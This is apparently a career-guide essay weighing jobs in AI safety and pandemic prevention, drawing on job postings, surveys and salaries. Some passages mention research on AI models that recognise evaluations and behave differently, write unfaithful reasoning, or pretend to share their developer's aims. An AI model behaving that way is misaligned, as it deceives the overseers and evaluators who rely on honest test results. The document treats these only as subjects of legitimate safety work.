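In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a particular job. The median was $2.5 million for a technical AI safety researcher and $950,000 for a policy researcher working on extreme biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Only 18 people answered, and 80,000 Hours warns that the results are hard to interpret. Still, these respondents valued the AI researcher 2.6 times as highly, so they evidently did not think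 the smaller field necessarily gains more from each recruit.

A later figure for AI safety is a twentieth of the 2018 one. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives a median value of $125,000 for one more technical researcher of the kind who graduates from MATS, a mentoring programme, based on 50 usable responses from readers of one blog who had experience in the field. The 2018 question set a higher standard, though, because it specified someone able to get a job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter noted that even a rounded $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding a person to a MATS cohort. Another objected that the extra person would probably be worse than the typical graduate respondents had been asked to value.

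### If everyone follows the same advice

A ranking of the world's problems is the same for every reader. If thousands of people act on it, many will compete for the same jobs, and each newcomer to the field will add less because of diminishing returns. Career advisers therefore also ask readers to consider personal fit and comparative advantage, which differ from person to person. Personal fit is how well somebody would do a job compared with others who might do it. Comparative advantage also takes into account what each of them would do otherwise.

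Suppose there is one post in AI safety and one in biosecurity. Ruth would do 100 units of good in the AI post and 80 in the biosecurity post, while Colin would do 90 and 30. Both would do more good in AI, and Ruth is better than Colin at either job. Together they would do 130 units of good if Ruth took the AI post and Colin took the biosecurity post, but 170 if they swapped. Ruth's comparative advantage is in biosecurity because she would do only 20 units less good there than in AI, whereas Colin would do 60 less.

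If some generalists leave AI for biosecurity, as Ajeya proposed, the same reasoning suggests that those who would lose least by switching should go first. The case for each further move weakens as more people join biosecurity.

Employers can help by saying which people they struggle to find. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described their hiring needs. The published summary reports that organisations have a hard time finding Mandarin speakers, people with policy experience, strong chiefs of staff, and European citizens who know about AI, though it does not put a monetary value on a hire. A Mandarin speaker with a policy background can infer that she probably has few substitutes, which she could not have inferred from the size of the field.

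An employer's choice between candidates doesn't account for comparative advantage. The AI employer offers Ruth the job because she would do 100 there and Colin 90. It has little reason to find out that Colin would do only 30 in biosecurity. Ruth knows her own alternatives but probably not his. Before accepting, she can ask the employer how close the runner-up was, though an employer who wants her to say yes may exaggerate the gap.

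## Jobs in AI risk

How easily an employer could replace a newcomer depends on the job, and jobs in AI safety range from studying how models work internally to running payroll. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed the largest public record of what employers want, which is three years of AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board tags each post with its most important skills. Research was the most common tag, at 43 per cent of posts, followed by policy at 24 per cent and software engineering at 21 per cent. The mix varies a good deal by employer.

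| Employer | Posts | Research | Policy | Another common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | Information security, 49% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | 30% | Outreach, 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% | Software engineering, 24% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% | Information security, 20% |

More than half of the posts came from employers that Zurek left unclassified, many of them small companies. Of the 386 public posts, 215 were at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so one employer accounts for most of that row.

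Job advertisements show which skills employers ask for, but not which posts stay empty, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising. Zurek's other work, the May 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, is the fullest source on shortages. It gathers about three years of writing on hiring by people in the field. Zurek had been in the field for only four months, and warns that most of the material comes from a few people, chiefly at the training programme MATS and Coefficient Giving.

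Few AI risk jobs are advertised as open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open posts at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. It classes 6 per cent of them, about four posts, as early-career because their titles contained a word such as "junior" or their descriptions asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. Almost half had neither label, and some of those employers may well accept beginners. Only 11 posts stated a minimum level of experience, and the median was four years.

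### Research and research management

A technical researcher designs and runs experiments on AI models and writes up the results. A notice on Effective Altruism's opportunities board offered £65,000 to £145,000 for people to study how oversight of models can fail. Applications closed in May 2026. One topic was evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Another was unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes down are not the ones that produced its answer. The employer wanted scientists to design and analyse the experiments and engineers to build tools for running them at scale.

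AI companies, government institutes, non-profits and universities all employ people to work on AI risk, and most newcomers enter through a fellowship. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical employers mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of work. A majority expected that within two years they would value Connectors, who come up with new lines of research, more than they do now, because AI systems would be doing more of the daily experimental work.

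AI tools may already favour experienced staff. According to MATS Research, senior engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code, whereas junior engineers often accept it and somebody later has to rewrite it. The employers expected that they would need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. This is a forecast, and MATS has not systematically checked whether the forecasts in its 2024 report were accurate.

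A research manager meets researchers regularly, helps them narrow a project to a size they can finish, and deals with whatever is holding it up. According to Zurek's review, research managers are particularly hard to recruit, and they don't need to be great researchers themselves. Some employers think an experienced manager from another field can learn enough about the research in weeks, while others think such a person would struggle. A competent researcher who prefers helping colleagues to running experiments would satisfy both groups, and may face less competition for management jobs than for research jobs.

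### Research and implementation at AI companies

The largest AI companies divide technical safety work into research and implementation. For example, a researcher might find that a small add-on model can detect requests for help building a weapon. An implementer would then have to fit that detector into a product that millions of people use, without making the main model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

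MATS Research reports that nobody can study this work outside the companies, and that it takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. The companies therefore rely heavily on their existing engineers, who know the systems and the production standards. Candidates from fellowships outside the companies have a better chance at research posts, especially if they have a speciality such as testing language models. MATS suggests that fellowships should give participants large shared codebases to work on, which would teach some of the missing skills.

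The realistic route for an outsider who wants to do implementation may be to join a company as an ordinary engineer and transfer later. A company that hires from inside can also move 50 engineers to safety work without advertising any posts. Some large organisations had room for more people and could have supervised them, but internal headcount limits prevented hiring.

AI companies can pay very well. *AI safety trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track* (Bennett, 2026) gives a range of $266,000 to $555,000 plus equity for machine-learning engineers on OpenAI's Integrity team in San Francisco, who find and prevent misuse, and $288,000 to $425,000 for an analyst of risks from AI agents. Bennett writes for a job-board company, which has an interest in making the field sound lucrative. Much of the abuse that an integrity team deals with is probably too small in scale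 to count as an AI safety problem.

### Information security

Security staff try to break into their employer's systems, fix the weaknesses they find, and decide who or what may access sensitive material. In the summer of 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advertised on Effective Altruism's board for an AI security researcher. The researcher would attack Apollo's software, its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running AI systems) and the controls on what its AI agents can reach, then build lasting fixes. Apollo offered £144,000 to £189,000 in London or $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco. The top of the San Francisco range is only slightly above the bottom of OpenAI's range for integrity engineers.

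In Zurek's data, 314 of the AI companies' 645 posts had the information security tag, more than had the research tag. Anthropic placed 253 of the posts, and the share with the security tag was nearly as high there as at the other companies. But 80,000 Hours lists only the posts it considers relevant to AI safety or security, so the figure partly reflects its choices and doesn't mean that half of all the companies' vacancies are in security.

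Evidence suggests a shortage of security experts. People who answered a 2023 survey often named them as a group the field needed, and Zurek's review found very few programmes that train people for this work. Frequent advertising alone doesn't show a shortage, because it can also reflect fast growth in an area where recruits are easy to find. Governments need security experts too. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised on Effective Altruism's board for a senior engineer to automate the security controls around its research.

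Cybersecurity may be one of the easier jobs for an experienced outsider to enter, because people can learn much of it at a bank or an ordinary software company. Demand is hard to predict because AI models have become good at finding security flaws. Zurek thinks the value of new training programmes depends on how this affects cybersecurity work, and would like someone to forecast the effect properly.

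### Policy and law

Policy staff spend much of the week in meetings and writing memos, briefs and reports that explain technical matters to non-specialists. Some do legal or policy research at think tanks, some lobby legislators, and others write internal rules or handle compliance at AI companies. In August 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 14 open posts with the UK government and 7 at the American think tank RAND, some of which may be in biosecurity. It also listed 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, counting safety, policy and security posts together.

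State governments have started hiring as well. In July 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job for an AI cybersecurity policy analyst in Mather, California. The analyst would review incidents, analyse policy and coordinate the parties involved in AI safety reporting across the state.

Technical ability is not enough for these jobs. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. People mostly learn this by working in government, often as interns. Successful candidates also have to accept partial wins and build relationships with people who disagree with them. Some posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels. A few employers take beginners. The spring 2026 list *Jobs*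 includes an entry-level associate post in Washington at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

A lawyer will usually need a second skill. Only 44 of the 3,654 posts in Zurek's data were tagged "legal", and 27 of those were also tagged "policy".

It is unclear how hard policy jobs are to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes public information about policy organisations' hiring needs as close to zero, and Zurek is less certain about this area than about any other. The most comprehensive public account dates from 2023, before much of the current law existed. Newer, unpublished data suggests that employers want experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and policy. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, so its findings don't make up for the missing information.

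### Evaluation and audit

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and check whether a company's safeguards work. Until recently, they often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model's training and question staff as well as run tests.

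Embedded evaluator is a new kind of job. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic may require narrow redactions to their findings but has no veto.

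OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

New laws should add to the demand. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent verification of AI and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In the European Union, the AI Office gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. Enforcement requires government staff who can judge a company's technical evidence. Legal duties probably create steadier work than voluntary pledges, which companies can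 abandon. An annual audit requirement creates work every year, though a registry alone doesn't oblige anyone to hire an auditor.

The available hiring figures show fast growth from a very small base. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, but CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026, though it mainly tests how well models do industry-specific tasks. If five AI companies each admitted three teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 90 evaluators, almost twice METR's staff.

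Far more money may be coming. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which is at least $400 million a year in total. If half of that $400 million went on staff who cost $400,000 a year each, it would pay for 500 people. Some would probably be consultants Accenture already employs, so there could be far fewer openings for newcomers.

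Evaluators need to know how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires them to hold no equity in the company they assess. This could exclude some of the best-informed candidates, since former employees often keep their shares.

Who pays the evaluators also matters to someone choosing this career. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, while METR and other non-profits plan to use their own money. In CNBC's report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable finding will lose business.

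### Operations and field-building

Operations staff draw up contracts, pay salaries, organise recruitment and answer the shared mailbox. Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but find it harder to hire outsiders to manage research programmes or staff development, because those jobs require familiarity with AI safety.

Senior people, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, seem particularly scarce. An organisation that cannot find one may be unable to grow, even if it has money for more researchers. According to Zurek's review, employers want experienced managers who care about the mission, but they find juniors who care about it and experienced managers who don't. Zurek relies on unpublished data and interviews, including five with senior operations professionals, so the claim is plausible but hard to check.

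Employers often want experience even for less senior posts. According to the list *Jobs*, the research non-profit FAR AI wanted an executive operations assistant with five to nine years of experience in spring 2026. Constellation, a research centre in the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted a research programme coordinator with one to four years.

Field-builders run courses and fellowships, select the participants, and introduce promising people to employers. They need to know which skills the field lacks and who is working on what, which is hard to learn from outside the field. Students who organise AI safety groups at universities are the obvious recruits, but most of them want to become researchers, partly because research pays better. Few programmes train field-builders. The Astra Fellowship's field-building track had two fellows in the first half of 2026. A separate programme, the Generator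 Residency, then replaced it.

Zurek thought there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a reader of the review questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but share no community or job title that employers could use to find them. Another reader still found the claim astounding, because environmental, labour and religious movements have done similar work for decades and have their own networks. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, for example, has chapters in every state. This reader suspected that employers were looking in the wrong places. If so, an experienced union organiser might be a better candidate than one would expect from the job descriptions.

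### Grantmaking

Grantmakers decide which projects get philanthropic money. In a typical week, a grantmaker might read proposals, talk to an applicant's former colleagues, write a recommendation for whoever approves the grant, and try to persuade someone to start an organisation that doesn't exist yet. One call for proposals can attract 500 projects. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how Coefficient Giving funded two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Coefficient Giving would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

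*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the headcount and had little confidence in it. If they distribute $1 billion in 2026, roughly what Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend, each will be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

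In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2026) expects a new recruit there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says a successful applicant would be unusually hard to replace, because hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. When a strong candidate declines an offer, the team often has one fewer grantmaker and the money goes unspent for another year.

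Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours differ somewhat on how to get these jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that even entry-level posts are hard to get, and advises most people to gain experience in another AI safety job first. Muehlhauser says generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and gives four examples from his own team. A reader pointed out that all four had been at Harvard or Oxford.

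Other readers doubted that there was any shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch calculated that with about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, there would be only 28 people per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing new people into the field, so the number already there is a poor measure of the workload. That is reasonable, but it means the need for grantmakers depends on how fast funders want the field to grow.

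The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants, objected that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that such groups may want to diversify their funders, or may have good uses for the money that still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. He added that in other cases his team hadn't had time to reassess the group. So the shortage depends partly on the funder's standards. Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. That would move money faster, but would probably lead to more bad grants.

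Muehlhauser was also recruiting when he wrote the post, and his employer funds 80,000 Hours. The reports of unfilled jobs from him and 80,000 Hours are useful evidence, but neither is a neutral judge of how much good a new grantmaker would do.

### Founding an organisation

Early on, founders do a bit of everything, including fundraising, hiring and a lot of administration. Many begin as researchers. Apollo Research grew out of MATS, which says that 10 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Halcyon Futures help people get started. But incubators and funders usually want evidence of credibility, which people mostly gain through research. Zurek thinks this filters out people who would run an organisation well but have no research background.

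The job advertisements support that concern. Among the 349 leadership posts in Zurek's data, 52 per cent had the management tag and only 9 per cent had the research tag. Many leaders may still need some technical knowledge, because the tags cover only the most important skills.

The evidence for a shortage of founders is mixed. Muehlhauser says dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, need founders, and he considers their supply another bottleneck. Zurek's review found no solid evidence of a shortage. It found no count of how many organisations people start each year or how many survive, and no public complaint from an incubator about a lack of promising founders. Both may be right, because a funder with its own list of projects can struggle to find leaders for them while incubators receive plenty of applications from people with other ideas.

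### Whether to join an AI company

Several of these jobs are at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether anyone should take them. Supporters say that staff can study a model long before its release and may be able to change how the company trains it. 80,000 Hours lists these jobs on its job board and thinks working at such a company, even outside the safety teams, can be the best career step for some of its readers.

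Critics argue that safety staff help their employer compete. A model that reliably does what its users want is easier to sell, and a respected safety team can reassure regulators and attract recruits who would otherwise stay away. Some critics also object to the job board, which sends readers straight to a company's advertisement without preparing them for the risks of working there.

Both arguments are weaker if an equally good candidate would otherwise take the job. The case for joining also depends heavily on the role. An engineer who spends years on ordinary products while hoping to transfer to safety directly strengthens the company commercially. A researcher who publishes a method that rival companies can also use has a better case for joining. Security work is harder to judge, because protecting a model from thieves also protects the company's lead.

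Recent events give some support to each side. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. If Balesni is right, staff may see much that they cannot safely act on.

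People can also have influence by leaving. Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the dangers, though the timing doesn't prove they changed his mind. Their warnings probably carried more weight because they had worked there, which is a reason both to join and to be willing to resign.

Embedded evaluation weakens the case for joining an AI company to get access. METR's six evaluators can see much of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, and they can publish their conclusions without working for the company. But there are very few such posts so far, and evaluators don't build the safeguards, so someone who wants to do that work still has to join an AI company.

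## Jobs in pandemic prevention

Biosecurity jobs are spread across small non-profits, public laboratories, universities, vaccine developers and governments. The field has no group of large employers comparable to the companies that build AI, where people worried about AI can apply for work. The jobs differ mainly in the stage of an outbreak they deal with: preventing it, detecting it, protecting people from infection, or treating those infected.

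### Preventing an outbreak

Companies that screen DNA orders need programmers as well as biologists. Aclid, which sells security and compliance software to biotech manufacturers, has advertised for an engineer to build tools that analyse genetic sequences and help customers follow the rules. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, works on the rules themselves. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026), its screening consortium can now nominate experts to a committee of ISO, the international standards body, and propose new standards there. IBBIS staff have to understand the science and get governments and rival companies to agree.

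Demand for screeners may grow. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make screening compulsory. Such a law would require DNA companies to buy software or hire staff, and a regulator would need people to check the companies.

Experts differ on how much room is left for newcomers. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours and published twelve anonymous answers. One expert thought screening had so many providers that competition among them was "somewhat acrimonious". Another saw plenty of unsolved problems for a capable young person to work on, and a third wanted software to assess hazards automatically rather than having to train tens of thousands of people to do it.

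Laboratory safety is a more established profession. Biosafety officers work wherever people handle dangerous microbes, including universities, companies and public health laboratories. NBACC, a US government biodefence laboratory, advertised for a *Biosafety Biosecurity Specialist II* to inspect laboratories up to the highest containment level, find out why accidents happened, train staff and visitors, and run the respirator programme. The Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) used federal money to write a model advertisement for a similar job, the *Biosafety Professional Competency-Based Position Description Template* (2025), for its members. The template describes the post as new, so some of these laboratories may be hiring their first biosafety officer.

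People enter biosafety work from either general health and safety or laboratory science. An expert quoted by Franz and Alexanian thought that former laboratory scientists usually made the best biosafety officers, but warned that the job involves a lot of paperwork. The same expert said that nobody really knows how laboratory accidents happen or what prevents them, and that spending a thousandth of government biodefence budgets on the subject would transform it. For the United States in 2026, that would be about $27 million. Careers in biosafety research barely exist yet, so a newcomer would probably have to create one.

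Treaty and governance work takes place at the United Nations, in foreign ministries and at policy institutes. In October 2025 Tessa and Anemone listed a UN post coordinating the Latin American and Caribbean work of the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which investigates alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) hires people to run meetings, write policy papers and negotiate with governments and scientists. Its *Program Associate/Program Officer, Global Biological Policy and Programs* post pays $66,000 to $100,000 and requires a master's degree. The *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Biological Policy and Programs* post requires a PhD, management experience and regular travel.

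Work on mirror bacteria is similar, and aims to stop anyone from making them. The main specialist employer is the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists and officials together to discuss rules. Its *People & Program Operations Lead* job listing describes an organisation of ten people, founded in 2024, and offers $120,000 to $150,000 for someone to manage recruitment and events. The Coefficient Giving writer estimated that about ten people work full-time on mirror bacteria. The fund alone has that many people, which suggests either that hardly anyone else does this work full-time or that the estimate is a little low.

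Policy researchers often cover several stages at once. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has advertised for two biosecurity policy managers who might work on subjects such as DNA screening, early warning, protective equipment, supply chains and tracing the source of an attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does comparable work in the United States, including research on AI and biosecurity policy that Sentinel Bio helps fund.

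Police, intelligence and defence agencies try to stop the people who might start an outbreak. Several of the experts want more talent there, but agencies rarely publish their successes, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much another analyst would help. 80,000 Hours advises applying in one's own country, because governments are less likely to trust foreigners with security work.

### Detecting an outbreak

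Health systems have mostly relied on alert doctors to notice a new disease when tests for known ones come back negative. In an earlier list of biosecurity projects, Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed that a small team take samples from travellers and analyse them with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. They thought even 100 random samples a day could make a big difference in some scenarios.

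SecureBio now works on roughly that scale. According to Tessa and Anemone, it collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in the latest respiratory season, or about 90 a day if the season lasted six months. It also sequences wastewater, and once detected a single measles infection in a sewer system serving more than a million people. Detecting known viruses like these shows that the system is sensitive, but not that it would recognise an engineered pathogen.

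SecureBio's *Metagenomics Scientist*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, describes one of the scientific roles behind this work. The scientist designs laboratory methods, runs the sequencing, automates sample preparation and works out why batches fail. SecureBio offered $130,000 to $150,000 and wanted a PhD with two years' experience or a master's degree with five. Its *Senior Research Associate* describes a more junior post, at $90,000 to $100,000, carrying out and improving the laboratory procedures.

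SecureBio has offered programmers more than either, at $165,000 to $190,000 for a software engineer and $195,000 to $220,000 for a senior engineer to run its cloud computing, with no biology required. The engineers are supposed to cut data processing time from about 12 hours to two. SecureBio's fastest detection so far took seven days from start to finish, so saving ten hours would shorten it by only about 6 per cent. The saving will matter more if the laboratory and delivery steps get faster and the total falls to three days, as SecureBio expects.

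Public institutions and universities do related work, often with broader aims than catching an extreme pandemic:

- SSI's *Researcher/Postdoc for development of NGS-based Wastewater Surveillance Frameworks* offers a two-year post at Denmark's national institute for infectious disease. The researcher combines virology, epidemiology and computing for a project to make European wastewater monitoring more consistent.
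- The University of Wisconsin–Madison has sought a scientist to sequence viruses from wastewater and write programs that look for both known and new pathogens.
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Software Engineer* (2026) is a job in a group that analyses biological data for national security, including biological defence and public health.

Detection needs more than better sequencing. One expert told Franz and Alexanian that people neglect the design of the whole system, such as how to combine data from different sources. Another wanted studies comparing the costs and benefits of different kinds of monitoring, and how these vary between countries. A health economist could do such a study without handling samples.

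### Protecting people from infection

Respirators and clean air protect against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified. Some engineers are developing reusable respirators that fit better than disposable masks. Others work on filters, glycol vapours that disinfect the air, or far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light. Far-UVC inactivates airborne germs and appears to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal ultraviolet.

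Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, mostly funds and coordinates research in this area. In August 2026 Effective Altruism's opportunities board listed a job there as a respiratory protection programme officer, paying $122,000 to $165,000. The officer would do research, recommend grants and advise on policy for protecting critical workers. Blueprint has also advertised for an indoor air researcher with a strong technical or scientific background to interview scientists and companies, test its ideas on them and present the results. Its *Project AIR (Airborne Infection Resilience) Program Director* describes a more senior job, planning a research programme to get far-UVC developed and into use.

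Blueprint also needs people with political skills, and has sought a government affairs director who would start with policies to make enough protective equipment available in a crisis. A hospital may have no reason to buy better respirators in an ordinary year, so a good design can fail for lack of customers. One expert said that reusable equipment likewise needs a business case as well as good engineering.

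Funding for this work seems to be increasing. A recruiter's advertisement, EQL Tech's *Managing Director*, says Blueprint raised $17.5 million in 2025. In July 2026, Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections, was hiring a science lead and someone for strategy and operations. The fund also covers ordinary colds and flu, so an employee there might contribute a lot to pandemic protection without being counted among the 160 specialists.

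### Vaccines and drugs

The vaccine partnership CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2026) reprints a June speech in which CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, called this an "imperative". Developing vaccines requires virologists and immunologists, as well as statisticians to design trials, engineers to manufacture the doses and specialists in drug regulation.

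Some of the jobs don't involve laboratory work. In June 2026 CEPI was looking for a senior manager to work with defence and security organisations, and 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that campaigns for faster medical research, wanted someone to build partnerships for its work on clinical trials. Distribution problems can delay even a finished vaccine. According to 80,000 Hours, problems with financing, public communication and training health workers slowed the rollout of the R21 malaria vaccine.

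Two of the experts interviewed by Franz and Alexanian thought that 100 days would be too slow for the worst pandemics. If infections doubled every week and nothing else slowed them, 1,000 infections would become about 20 million in the 100 days before the first dose was ready. This is a strong argument for stockpiling respirators, but they only protect people for a while, and somebody still has to develop the vaccine. Countries may also face slower outbreaks, in which a vaccine after 100 days would be soon enough to save most of the people at risk.

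### Jobs joining AI and biology

AI companies and outside groups guard against misuse by testing how much biology AI models know and whether the models' safeguards work. SecureBio's *Senior Software Engineer, AI Benchmarking* describes an engineer who runs such tests before and after a model's release, keeps them up to date and investigates unexpected model behaviour. Biologists write the questions and judge whether the answers would be useful in practice. SecureBio built a set of very difficult biology tasks for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

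Written tests cannot show whether people with an AI model's help would succeed in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studies AI in laboratory biology and runs experiments to inform policy on DNA synthesis. It expected to hire an evaluation lead, a policy lead and a behavioural scientist in 2026. Behavioural science is relevant because the results of laboratory studies with AI models depend on how people use the model as well as on the information it provides.

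AI companies hire for this work directly. In July 2026 Google DeepMind was hiring someone to lead its analysis of how people might misuse its models to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. BioTrust, a start-up that Sentinel Bio helped create, was recruiting engineers and a credentials specialist to help AI companies check who is requesting access to sensitive capabilities. Sentinel Bio has offered $123,000 to $170,000 for programme officers to make grants on AI and biosecurity.

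Other people explain the risks to policymakers. In May 2026 the Council on Strategic Risks, a security institute, led congressional staff through a scenario about an AI-enabled biological threat. The Coefficient Giving writer wants a permanent team to give such demonstrations and update them as models improve, because watching a model coach a novice is more vivid than reading a report.

A vivid demonstration can also mislead. It can show that a model gives good advice without showing that a novice could complete the work, and an audience may not notice the difference. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* quotes one expert who fears that AI may greatly accelerate biological risk and another who thinks the subject is in a phase of hype. Someone who briefs politicians therefore needs to know enough biology to answer a sceptical specialist, and to avoid claiming more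 than the evidence supports.

### Ten projects that need an owner

The Coefficient Giving writer lists ten projects for people willing to take charge of a problem, either by founding an organisation or by joining an existing one. Each project has a tentative target. The writer rarely says which skills are needed, so the skills in the last column are inferred from the work involved.

| Project | Target | Useful skills |
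|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpiles | Six months' supply for critical workers in three countries by the end of 2027 | Procurement, logistics, lobbying |
| Testing the safeguards of DNA and AI companies | A permanent testing team by mid-2027 | Security testing, biology, law |
| Demonstrations of AI's biological abilities | Briefings for all relevant US congressional offices and agencies, and five other jurisdictions, by mid-2027 | Biology, AI, public speaking |
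| Policy on mirror bacteria | Binding restrictions wherever scientists could develop them by the end of 2028 | Diplomacy, law, some biology |
| Turning bedrooms into clean rooms | A tested guide that lets untrained households cut particles 1,000-fold for a week, by the end of 2027 | Mechanical engineering, aerosol science |
| Respirators from household materials | A design that gives the same protection for four hours, by the end of 2027 | Mechanical engineering, user testing |
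| Cheap particle sensors | A working design that costs under $1 to stockpile or that factories could quickly mass-produce, by the end of 2027 | Electronics, manufacturing |
| Larger food reserves | A 25 per cent increase in three major industrial economies by the end of 2027 | Agricultural policy, economics, logistics |
| Public awareness | Three full-time journalists and ten regular newsletters on the subject, and graduates who rank it among the ten most pressing threats, by the end of 2027 | Journalism, communication |
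| Finding leaders for these and other projects | A capable owner for each by the end of 2026 | Recruitment, a good network |

The clean rooms are meant to protect people from a pathogen that persists outdoors, as mirror bacteria might. Using tape and towels, the writer's colleagues cut the number of the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold, so reaching the target would take roughly another 33-fold reduction. The team is unsure how much protection people would need. A reader pointed out that the designs rely on electric fans, which would stop in a power cut, so an engineer on this project might have to solve that problem first.

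#### Respirators for critical workers

The respirator project would let people who run water, power, food and medical services keep working during a deadly pandemic. Its target is for at least three countries, with a combined population of at least 500 million, to hold enough respirators for all their critical workers for six months. The United States, Japan and Germany together would meet the population target, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom would fall short by more than half. ProEquip, which Coefficient Giving funds, is already working on a stockpile for the United States.

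The number of respirators needed for a stockpile depends heavily on their type. If one person in ten is a critical worker, a population of 500 million has 50 million critical workers. Giving each a new disposable mask every day for 180 days would take 9 billion masks, whereas 50 million reusable respirators might be enough, plus replacement filters. At an assumed $20 each, the reusable ones would cost $1 billion before filters, storage and delivery. Governments would probably have to pay for some of this. The writer thinks private philanthropy may be able to pay for stockpiles on the necessary scale, but $1 billion is more than six times what Coefficient Giving granted for biosecurity in part of 2026.

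A project leader would have to decide who counts as a critical worker, compare respirators for fit and comfort, negotiate with manufacturers, and plan how to deliver the equipment from warehouses to workplaces within days. Someone who has run a military supply chain or bought equipment for a health service may be better prepared for this than a virologist. The leader would still need specialists to test whether the respirators work, and someone who knows how to get funding into a national budget.

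#### Food for a year without farming

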